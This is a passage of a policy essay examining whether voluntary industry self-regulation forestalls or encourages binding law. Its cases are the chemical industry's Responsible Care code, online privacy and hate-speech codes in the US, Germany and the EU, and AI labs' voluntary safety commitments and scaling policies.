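or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Trust would have to rise three and a half times as much as fear for the two effects to cancel out. If trust rose and fear didn't, support would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for most surveys to detect.

This treats correlations as causes, which may be wrong. A lab can change how much people trust it without changing the temperament, politics or experience that makes some people trusting. Bullock and colleagues say that only experiments could establish causation.

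### The missing experiment

Each of these surveys measured opinion only once. The two polls from June 2026 found strong support for binding rules about two months after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which rules out a collapse in demand for regulation but not a smaller change. Polls that used the same questions before and after that decision, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), come closer to measuring its effect.

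No published experiment appears to have randomly varied what people learn about an AI lab's restraint and then measured their demand for regulation. In one of the two closest experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of strict oversight and of stopping AI development altogether. This shows that news of a danger can raise demand for regulation, but the news was about misuse and did not describe a company restraining itself.

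An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied a company's safeguards. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that the project had safeguards, and others that it had none. But the researchers measured support for the project, not for a law.

An experiment that filled the gap could randomly assign people to six groups.

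| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No AI news | An unrelated story about technology |
| Released | A lab discovers that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks, and releases it |
| Withheld | The lab makes the same discovery and withholds the model |
| Withheld, with a call for law | The same story, and the lab's chief executive asks for a law |
| Partial pledge | Most leading labs promise to let outsiders test their models, but two refuse |
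| Full pledge | All leading labs make that promise |

Comparing the first three groups would separate the effect of the restraint from the effect of the whole announcement. Adding the fourth group would separate the restraint from the lobbying that usually accompanies it. Comparing the two pledges would test whether breadth matters as much for AI as it did in the environmental experiments of 2013 to 2016. Using an invented lab would make participants' existing views of Anthropic or OpenAI less likely to decide their answers, and the researchers could tell them afterwards that the story was fictional.

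Everyone would then rate several laws that differ in strictness, from one requiring labs to publish test results to one letting a regulator block releases. The stricter laws are needed because 89 percent of people already favor mandatory disclosure, which leaves little room to detect reinforcement by asking about disclosure alone. The researchers would also measure the four beliefs that Kim and colleagues identified: whether the lab is credible, how serious the danger is, whether a law is needed, and whether it is feasible.

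Such a study has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting an effect as small as Walmart's, about a seventh of a standard deviation, would take nearly 800 people per group, or about 4,700 in total. The study would need fewer people if everyone also rated the laws before reading.

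Measuring whether people act would require an even larger sample. The researchers could offer to send a message to each participant's representative in Congress, asking for a law. If 10 percent accepted in one group and 7 percent in another, the restraint would have reduced the campaign's support by almost a third, but the study would need about 1,400 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the questions a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts long enough to matter to a legislature.

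## The chemical industry's safety code and the laws that followed

Unlike the survey experiments, Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of safety and environmental practice, offers evidence from decades of voluntary restraint. Congress kept passing laws on the same subjects during those decades. This evidence has a serious weakness, because the same accidents led both companies to restrain themselves and politicians to write laws.

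### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In August 1985 another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, leaked a different chemical and sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it harder to argue that such accidents happened only abroad.

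The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), launched the Community Awareness and Emergency Response program in 1985. The program encouraged plant managers to tell neighbors about the chemicals on site and to plan for emergencies with local officials. The association then adopted a broader code, Responsible Care, from its Canadian counterpart. Phillips, who managed the code for the association, dates its adoption to October 1988, while most researchers date it a year later.

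| Year | Industry's own steps | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Community Awareness and Emergency Response | |
| 1986 | | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act |
| 1988 or 1989 | Responsible Care | |
| 1990 | National advertising for the code | Clean Air Act amendments |
| 1994 | Optional outside reviews | |
| 2002 | Security rules for members; decision to require outside certification | |
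| 2006 | | Power to regulate security at chemical sites |
| 2016 | | Reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act |

Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

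About 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data belonged to the safety program in 1990. These were mostly large firms, though, and Phillips later put members' share of American production capacity at about 90 percent. It matters whether that counts as the whole industry, because in the American experiments even a few holdouts weakened the effect of self-regulation on support for regulation.

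For years, members graded themselves. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that at first only a consultant saw each company's results. From 1994, members could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their procedures. The team checked whether a company had procedures, such as a plan for transport accidents, but not whether they worked. The company decided who could read the report. By mid-2000, about half of the members had undergone a review. The association said it had never expelled a member, although some firms reportedly resigned when it pressed them to do more.

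In 2002 the association made outside certification compulsory and told members to report performance data for publication. Phillips gives several reasons, including calls for independent oversight and performance that had leveled off in some areas.

### What happened to the laws

The right-to-know law of October 1986 came before Responsible Care, so the code can't have delayed it. The earlier emergency program might have, but Congress passed the law the year after the program began. The law created local committees to plan for chemical emergencies, much as the program had encouraged managers to do voluntarily. Unlike the program, it also required manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and it required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

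Here the law may have influenced the code. Companies' first reports covered 1987, so their pollution figures were becoming public just as the association was adopting Responsible Care. The industry was unpopular, and the upcoming disclosures gave it a good reason to promise improvement.

The Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 are the best candidate for a law that the code shaped. Section 112(r) requires plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, observe that the association was developing Responsible Care around the time Congress was debating these amendments, and that the two have much in common. Both require companies to manage a danger without specifying how far they must reduce it. Legislators may have concluded from the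 code that such planning was workable, which is the feasibility channel that Kim and colleagues describe. Or the association may have developed the code because it already expected such a requirement.

Other parts of the same law went well beyond the code, requiring plants to install pollution controls as good as those of the best performers in their category. Responsible Care didn't persuade Congress to settle for planning requirements, if that was what companies had hoped.

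It is more plausible that the code delayed legislation after the attacks of September 2001, which raised fears that terrorists would target chemical plants. The association added security requirements to Responsible Care in June 2002. A Senate committee approved a security bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it, and Congress didn't authorize federal security rules until October 2006. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded to research critical of the code partly by pointing to its new security program, which was mandatory and had outside verification.

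Still, the security program may have contributed little to the four-year wait, because companies also lobbied against the bill and control of the Senate changed after the November 2002 election. The association later supported federal rules, which would also bind companies that weren't members.

The code had no visible effect on the 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The 1976 law gave the EPA so little power over chemicals already on sale that the agency rarely restricted them. The reform requires the EPA to evaluate their risks by set deadlines. Congress took 40 years to pass it, and Responsible Care existed for most of that time, but Congress had done just as little in the 12 years before the code. By 2016 the association supported the reform, partly because companies preferred one national system to a growing number of state laws.

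Phillips reports that 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond what regulation required in 1988, and only 25 percent did by 2002. Phillips doesn't explain the calculation, and the association had an interest in presenting its code as ahead of its time. But if the code had held back the law, the code would probably have stayed further ahead. The figures can't show whether Congress and the EPA would have done more without the code.

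### Whether members behaved better

King and Lenox used the inventory created by the 1986 law to study 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release, and scored each plant by

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

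in standardized units. This way, a plant didn't get a bad score merely for being large or for making an inherently dirty product.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the code began. From 1990 to 1996, their scores also improved more slowly than non-members' scores, by 0.045 points a year, or roughly a ninth of the usual spread in annual changes. When King and Lenox compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because so few firms had done either. So they were cautious about saying the code slowed improvement, but more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

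After 1990, the annual rate of improvement in raw emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public scrutiny toward companies that hadn't joined. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to real progress even though the code had apparently not caused it.

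But companies chose whether to join, and those with the hardest cleanup ahead may have been the most eager. Members could then look worse than non-members even if the code was reducing their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by using reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join. The code would then also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution, so comparing it with similar plants whose owners stayed out would be fairer.

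An early draft found no reduction in air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The final study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

The estimate changed so much between versions that its exact size is unreliable. The method also assumes that what Dow does in New Jersey doesn't affect what it does in Louisiana. If Dow paid for the New Jersey cleanup by spending less in Louisiana, membership would look worse than it was. But neither version found the improvement that the code was supposed to bring, and neither did King and Lenox.

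The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the benefit is uncertain but could be large. Companies lose money when a plant explodes, so they may mainly have needed advice on prevention, which the code gave them. Cutting emissions mostly benefits other people, so companies have little reason to pay for it under a code without penalties.

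Compulsory certification, in force from 2005, doesn't seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. This may be because certifiers examined how companies managed risks but did not set limits on emissions or accidents.

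The external auditor in the September 2026 AI accord could have the same problem. In Switzerland, external audits were one of the conditions under which voluntary action weakened support for a law. An auditor who only confirms that a lab has a safety process could therefore reassure the public without making any model safer. Outsiders would also find this harder to notice than in the chemical industry, because AI labs don't publish uniform figures like those in the toxic-release inventory, which let researchers compare signatories with other companies.

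### What the public and the regulators noticed

The association wanted to change public opinion. Its polls, which King and Lenox cite, showed favorable views of the industry falling from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavorable views rose from 40 to 58 percent. Only people living close to a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

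EWG, an environmental campaign group that analyzed the industry's internal documents, reports that the association tested every part of the code's launch on the public beforehand. The association emphasized a commitment to improve because that message had done best in polls and focus groups. In April 1990 the industry spent nearly $3 million on print advertisements for the code, and it committed $10 million a year to public outreach for the five years from 1991.

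Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a 2007 study by Michael Givel, which used previously confidential documents from the association to argue that the code was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The association's lobbying is consistent with that argument. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), a report for the campaign group U.S. PIRG, found that the association had opposed expanding the right-to-know law while advertising the code. When U.S. PIRG phoned chemical companies with basic questions, more than three quarters didn't answer them.

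These accounts come mostly from critics, and companies can want good publicity and still take safety seriously. A more sympathetic observer, who sat on the association's public advisory panel for seven years, concluded in *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation could achieve part of what government regulation would, but not nearly enough.

The advertising seems to have failed. Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told the Canadian association in an interview (CCPA (2002)) that the industry had greatly reduced emissions and improved safety with "practically no improvement whatever in reputation". Phillips also conceded that the code had won little recognition or support from outsiders. If they are right, the code probably did little to reduce the general public's demand for regulation.

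Investors may have been more impressed by the code. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices more after the industry's major crisis, and less after the code began. Perhaps investors thought the code made a political backlash less likely. But by then Congress had also passed some of the laws they had feared, so they had fewer to worry about.

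Regulators also seem to have treated members of Responsible Care differently. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection was no lower, because accidents and complaints can also prompt inspections. Planned inspections don't depend on a plant's current performance, so it is hard to attribute the difference to better safety among members.

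The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, had a similar effect even though the agency had promised it wouldn't. The program asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no extra scrutiny for refusing and no relief for joining. But Innes and Sam (2008) found that participants had fewer inspections. The program was voluntary but run by the government, so it isn't a pure case of self-restraint. Together, the two studies suggest that restraint can weaken the enforcement of existing laws, even where it doesn't stop Congress from passing new ones. Polls about whether people want more regulation would not measure this effect.

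### Separating the code from the alarm

Nash found environmental codes at only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Most were in industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug companies also make hazardous chemicals, but people thought better of them, and their industry had no plans for a code. Codes seem to have appeared where demand for regulation was already high, as the economic models of preemption predict.

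The Responsible Care code and the laws of 1986 and 1990 all followed within six years of Bhopal. This shows that voluntary restraint does not reliably prevent regulation, at least when a disaster is recent, but it does not show that the code encouraged Congress to act.

Germany comes closer to showing that a voluntary promise can forestall regulation, because its government appears to have given something up in return. In March 1995 German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions relative to output by up to 20 percent by 2005. The government shelved an energy tax it had been considering and postponed rules on the use of waste heat. A new government introduced energy taxes in 1999, with lower rates for manufacturers. The promise may have delayed the taxes by about four years and won industry better terms. Any such gain came from negotiating with ministers and did not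 depend on voters changing their minds.

Even this isn't conclusive, because the tax might have stalled without any declaration. German leaders had wanted it to cover the whole European Union, so that their exporters wouldn't be at a disadvantage, and other countries were blocking it.

The chemical industry's history suggests that timing matters for AI. The emergency program and Responsible Care didn't stop Congress when Bhopal was recent and legislators were already working on bills. The German declaration concerned a slow-moving problem, and the government had little to lose by waiting. An AI accord signed soon after an alarming incident may therefore do little to stop a bill that already has strong support, but it could matter more if the alarm fades before legislators agree on a bill.

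## Voluntary codes for online platforms and the laws that followed

For years, members of Responsible Care graded themselves in private, which left critics with little to cite. Outsiders could usually measure how well companies followed the codes for websites and social networks, for example by counting the sites that posted a privacy notice or checking how quickly a company reviewed complaints. When companies fell short, officials who wanted a law could cite the figures. Germany and the European Union went on to pass laws. In the United States, the regulator asked Congress for a law because of the figures, but Congress didn't pass one, and the agency's next chairman dropped the request.

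### A deadline for American websites

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, preferred self-regulation when it first took up online privacy in the 1990s. In March 1998 it surveyed about 1,400 commercial websites. In the sample meant to represent all such sites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about how they used it. In response, Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, warned that companies could write privacy guidelines "or run the risk that Congress will do it for you," according to Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*.

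In July 1998, the FTC's chairman said in *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* that the government would need new powers unless the industry had broad and effective self-regulation programs by the end of the year (Pitofsky, 1998). The FTC didn't ask for a general privacy law when the deadline passed, and in July 1999 a majority of its commissioners chose to give self-regulation more time.

They did so despite a discouraging survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University. Culnan had looked for four practices: notice (telling people what a site collects), choice (letting them refuse further uses), access (letting them see and correct their data) and security. Only 10 percent of sites posted disclosures that touched on all four.

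In early 2000, the FTC again ran its own survey, covering a random sample of 335 busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest, and reported the results in *Privacy Online* (2000).

| What the site did | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four practices at least in part | 20% | 42% |
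| Displayed a seal from a private monitoring program | 8% | 45% |

Whether self-regulation was working depended on the measure. The share of sites disclosing anything had risen from 14 percent two years earlier, although part of the increase came from sampling busier sites. But most disclosures promised little, and few sites had joined a program that would check whether they kept their promises. The FTC had also made its test harder, mainly counting notices in 1998 and then grading their content once companies had posted them.

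In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law covering all four practices. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the request an unwarranted reversal of the agency's earlier acceptance of self-regulation.

### The law for children

Congress had already passed a privacy law for children, less than five months after the FTC's first report. Of the 212 children's sites in the 1998 survey, 89 percent collected personal information from children and 1 percent got a parent's permission first. The FTC asked for a law without first offering the industry more time.

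The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers children under 13, became law on 21 October 1998 as part of a huge spending package, so it didn't have to pass Congress on its own. It also had a narrow scope and protected a sympathetic group. In a survey that Pitofsky cited, 97 percent of parents whose children used the internet said websites shouldn't sell or rent children's information.

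The act gave voluntary codes a legal role. Under the US Code's *Safe harbors* (2002), a website can satisfy the rules by following guidelines that an industry group has written and the FTC has approved. A company that wants more flexible rules therefore has a reason to help write a good code, though it must still obey the law if it joins none.

Pitofsky had proposed the same arrangement for all commercial websites. It resembles the mixtures that Swiss participants preferred in the experiment on co-regulation.

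### Online advertisers and the missing ten percent

The advertising industry came much closer to full participation than websites did. In November 1999, several companies that placed advertisements across many websites and tracked the people who saw them announced the Network Advertising Initiative. Their code required notice and a way to refuse tracking. The companies also promised outside enforcement, or audits that would be published if no outside program was available within six months.

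The FTC's commissioners unanimously praised the code on 27 July 2000, but most of them still asked for a law. The code's members accounted for over 90 percent of the industry by revenue and advertisements served, according to the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000), but only a law could bind the rest, as well as new companies and members that left. The FTC suggested that the law treat compliance with a good code as compliance with the law, and thought this code would probably qualify.

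Swindle objected that the majority could neither name the companies in the remaining 10 percent nor show that they were doing harm, and saw no sense in regulating a whole industry because of them. Swindle also feared that companies would stop writing codes if a law followed anyway.

A few holdouts also mattered a great deal to the American officials in the 2016 experiment, though the researchers could only guess why. Holdouts mattered to the FTC's majority partly because the code might cover 90 percent of the industry now and much less later.

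The initiative's membership fell from 12 in November 2000 to five a year later and two in 2002 and 2003, according to *The National Advertising Initiative* by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy advocacy group. From 2002 the initiative also accepted associate members, who didn't have to follow the code.

*Many Failures*, the World Privacy Forum's later history of such efforts, argues that weak codes were "enough to fend off regulators until political winds blew in other directions." Membership fell as the threat of a law faded, which fits that argument. But online advertising also crashed in 2001, and some of the founding companies failed or merged, so part of the decline would have happened whatever Congress did.

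### Why the FTC stopped asking

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and appointed Muris chairman of the FTC. In October, Muris (2001) said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws." He said the FTC would spend 50 percent more on privacy and create a national list of people who didn't want telemarketing calls, but that it was too soon to recommend a general online privacy law.

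Muris called the industry's response to privacy concerns impressive, but the main reasons for waiting to legislate were different. A 1999 financial privacy law had produced huge numbers of notices that customers could barely understand. Rules for the internet alone would leave out most data collection, which happened offline. Nobody had good figures on what a law would cost, and the FTC could do more with its existing powers.

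One of those powers made voluntary promises partly binding. The FTC couldn't make a site adopt a privacy policy, but it could act against a site that broke its published policy, because that deceived customers. This gave companies some reason to keep their promises, but also to promise very little. According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, privacy groups and other commissioners complained that Muris's decision would penalize companies that had already adopted fair practices.

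It is hard to credit the codes with defeating the law, which might well have stalled even if no company had ever posted a privacy policy. Congress could have acted without the FTC, and FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* reported that most committee members at a Senate hearing in May 2000 seemed interested in some kind of legislation. But CBS News doubted at the time that Congress was serious.

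The codes probably mattered more by delaying legislation. The FTC first threatened to seek a law in July 1998 but did not ask Congress for one until May 2000, eight months before a new administration took office. The attacks of September 2001 then shifted attention to security. Supporters could still try again, as Lyon had argued, but they had a much worse opportunity the second time. Congress passed no general online privacy law in the next two decades, and California passed its own in 2018.

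### Germany turns a pledge into a duty

In 2015 Facebook, Google's YouTube and Twitter promised the German government to review and delete most illegal posts within 24 hours of a report.

The youth protection organization jugendschutz.net tested this in January and February 2017 by checking how the companies handled complaints from ordinary users. YouTube deleted 90 percent of the criminal content, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. The German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) acknowledges that the pledge "brought initial improvements", but uses these figures as the government's main evidence that the improvements were inadequate.

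The draft also turned the companies' own promises into duties.

| What companies promised in 2015 | What the 2017 draft required |
|---|---|
| User-friendly ways to report posts | A complaints procedure that is easy to find and always available |
| Review and deletion of most illegal reported posts within 24 hours | Removal of clearly illegal posts within 24 hours, and of other illegal posts within seven days |
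| German law as the standard | A list of offenses in the German criminal code |

The justice minister, Heiko Maas, announced the draft in March. It added a requirement to publish regular reports on complaints, and fines of up to 50 million euros for companies and 5 million for the individual responsible (Fortune, 2017). The governing parties introduced the bill in May and passed it at the end of June, and it took effect on 1 October 2017.

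YouTube had done most of what it promised but became subject to the same law as Twitter. The ministry judged the pledge by the whole group's results, so one company couldn't escape regulation by behaving well. This weakens each company's reason to keep a shared promise. A company that expects its rivals to fail may conclude that a law is coming anyway and decide not to spend money on keeping the pledge.

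### The same companies pass in Brussels

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, agreed a code on hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube on 31 May 2016. The companies promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. In the first check, 12 nongovernmental organizations in nine countries sent the companies 600 complaints over six weeks, according to the Commission's *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016).

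| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |

The first result missed the target, and the EU justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, threatened the companies with legislation. She said in Fortune (2016) that they would have to act quickly to show that "the non-legislative approach can work." Six months later the removal rate had doubled, and she concluded that self-regulation could work, as Rappler reported.

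In the first half of 2017, the German government used the companies' record to justify a law, while the European Commission used it to justify waiting. Differences between their tests partly explain this. Twitter removed 1 percent of the content reported in Germany's test but 37 percent in the second European test, described in the Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017). The German complaints came from ordinary users, whereas the European ones came from organizations and public bodies, whose complaints the companies may have taken more seriously.

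The officials also wanted different things. Jourová said in late 2017 that freedom of speech was "almost absolute" and that doubtful posts should stay online, according to Fortune (2018). On that view, a removal rate of 100 percent would have been a bad sign, because some complaints are mistaken. A measured shortfall in removals strengthens the argument of politicians who already want a law without making others want one.

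The improvement is also weaker evidence for self-regulation than it looks, because the companies may have been responding to actual or expected law the whole time. Jourová's threat and Germany's bill both came between the first two checks, and the German law was in force before the January 2018 results. The companies later slowed, and by 2022 they were reviewing only about 64 percent of complaints within 24 hours.

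By then the EU had adopted the Digital Services Act, a much broader law on how platforms handle illegal content and other risks. On 20 January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised version of the hate-speech code into the act's framework (European Commission, *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*). Companies now promise to review at least two thirds of the monitors' complaints within 24 hours, a stricter version of their 2016 promise.

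### When nobody can measure the promise

The EU's 2018 code on disinformation was harder to check. A panel of media groups, academics and others complained before the signing that it contained no measurable objectives. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it a few months after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. They promised steps such as labeling political advertisements and closing fake accounts.

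In 2020 European media regulators and the European Commission both assessed the code and found that companies applied it unevenly and supplied too little data for anyone to verify what they had done. This time the lack of data was an argument for legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act that December. A much more detailed code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and indicators to track their progress. Its drafters intended it to work alongside the new law.

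Twitter, since renamed X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Leaving gained it little, because the Digital Services Act was about to require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as election manipulation, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. American advertisers faced no such legal duty when they left their own code.

The EU's disinformation code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in July 2025. Signing it is still voluntary, but regulators can use it as a benchmark when they judge whether a large platform has reduced its risks, and auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. Making a commitment therefore carries more regulatory risk than it did before. In January 2025, before the change, Google said it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments. Companies will promise more when a promise has no legal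 consequences, so a code may have to become less ambitious before it can become part of the law. The EU has since written a code of practice for general-purpose AI models under its AI Act, but in that case the law came first.

### Facebook's board and its request for rules

Facebook tried to regulate itself and to influence what people asked of legislators. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, is a panel of outside experts that can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. Facebook put $130 million into a trust to fund the board. The company must obey the board's rulings on posts but can reject its advice on general policies.

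The board addressed the complaint that one company had too much power over speech. It had no say over how Facebook collected data or sold advertising, the subject of many proposed laws. The board may have reassured people who saw regulation mainly as a way to stop unfair deletions, but it gave people worried about privacy no reason to feel reassured.

In a 2019 newspaper article, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. The company later ran a large advertising campaign in favor of updated internet regulations. When it suspended Donald Trump's account in January 2021 and sent the decision to its Oversight Board for review, Facebook said it would prefer lawmakers to set the framework for such choices.

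This appears to be reinforcement, since the company is using its own restraint to argue for a law. But a company can also support regulation in general to get the kind it prefers. In March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed that platforms keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for finding unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, and critics said the rule would be harder on smaller rivals. The leading firm in Denicolò's model has the same motive for wanting a mandate.

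### What happened to public demand

The surveys give no sign that self-regulation satisfied the public. The FTC's 2000 report cites one in which 92 percent of people in online households didn't trust internet companies to keep their information confidential and 82 percent agreed that the government should regulate how companies used it. That survey followed two years of new privacy policies and seals. We don't know how many would have agreed in 1998, so self-regulation could have reduced demand from a higher level.

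In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom somewhat, rose from 39 percent in 2018 to 55 percent in 2023. The share who wanted technology companies to do so also rose, from 56 to 65 percent. If people saw government and company action as substitutes, we might expect support for one to rise as support for the other fell. But the pandemic and the 2020 election happened during this period, and most of the increase in support for government action came from Democrats, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of the companies' own efforts.

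No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether learning about a platform's code, or about the Oversight Board, changes support for a law. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on consumer companies, where real corporate pledges had small effects.

### Why the outcomes differed

Germany and the United States both had independent monitoring, so it can't explain why only Germany legislated. The FTC's surveys were more thorough than the German test, and the FTC reached the same conclusion. But it could only recommend a law. Maas belonged to a government whose parties held about four fifths of the seats in parliament, so companies and voters had good reason to believe his threat to legislate.

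Scandals probably helped the push for legislation in both countries. Early in 2000, the advertising company DoubleClick dropped a plan to link people's browsing to their names after an outcry. In Germany, anger about hateful posts grew as refugees arrived in 2015 and hadn't faded by 2017. The German government also moved faster, and its law was in force about seven months after the failed test. In the United States, an election, a stock market crash and a terrorist attack all happened while the question was still open.

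The EU adopted the Digital Services Act six years after its hate-speech code, so the code may have delayed legislation by several years. The act covers far more than either code did, and the EU would probably have passed some law even without the codes because of concern about the power of large platforms.

If the external auditor of the September 2026 AI accord publishes figures that outsiders can compare with the labs' promises, a bad result would give supporters of a law the kind of evidence Maas had. If the auditor gives only a general assurance, they would have to argue from the lack of evidence, as critics of the disinformation code did. But the accord's signatories face the US Congress, where even the FTC's detailed evidence of failure wasn't enough to get a law passed.

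## AI companies' voluntary commitments in the fight over binding rules

Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by early December 2026, so the main American fights over binding rules have taken place in the states. Opponents of state bills cited the labs' voluntary commitments as a reason to leave regulation to the federal government, while supporters cited them as proof that companies could comply. These arguments come from legislators and lobbyists, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but they show how self-restraint can affect a law even if voters never hear of it.

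### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised to let employees and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to publish the results. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to share information about dangers with governments and each other.

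The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the companies' voluntary commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS likewise argued in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding regulation.

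Where the voluntary commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that they also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Anthropic had published the first prominent framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

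### Whether frameworks make a law more likely

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of these frameworks, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they would make effective regulation more likely. He reasoned that legislators could use what companies already did to justify requiring it, and could tighten an existing policy rather than write rules from scratch. Labs would gain practice in the testing that a law would demand. And once a company had said publicly that it might have to stop, the idea that AI needs serious precautions would sound less extreme.

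Christiano did not think frameworks could replace a law, because some developers would never adopt them, nobody would check them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. If frameworks made regulation harder, Christiano wrote, that would be a reason for significant reservations about them.

The value of a voluntary framework depends largely on what would have happened without it. Christiano had mostly seen frameworks discussed where the likely alternative was less action. Critics compared them with something stricter. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, compared them with risk management in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, require that a reactor design be expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and engineers have to show that it meets that limit. The labs' frameworks specified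 which capabilities would trigger safeguards, but they didn't estimate the risk of catastrophe once those safeguards were in place or set a limit on it.

Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, expected labs to promote a weak version of these policies and policymakers to accept it, because policymakers would struggle to judge the details that separate a weak framework from a strict one. One remedy Campos proposed was for labs to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", so that nobody would mistake them for proof of safety.

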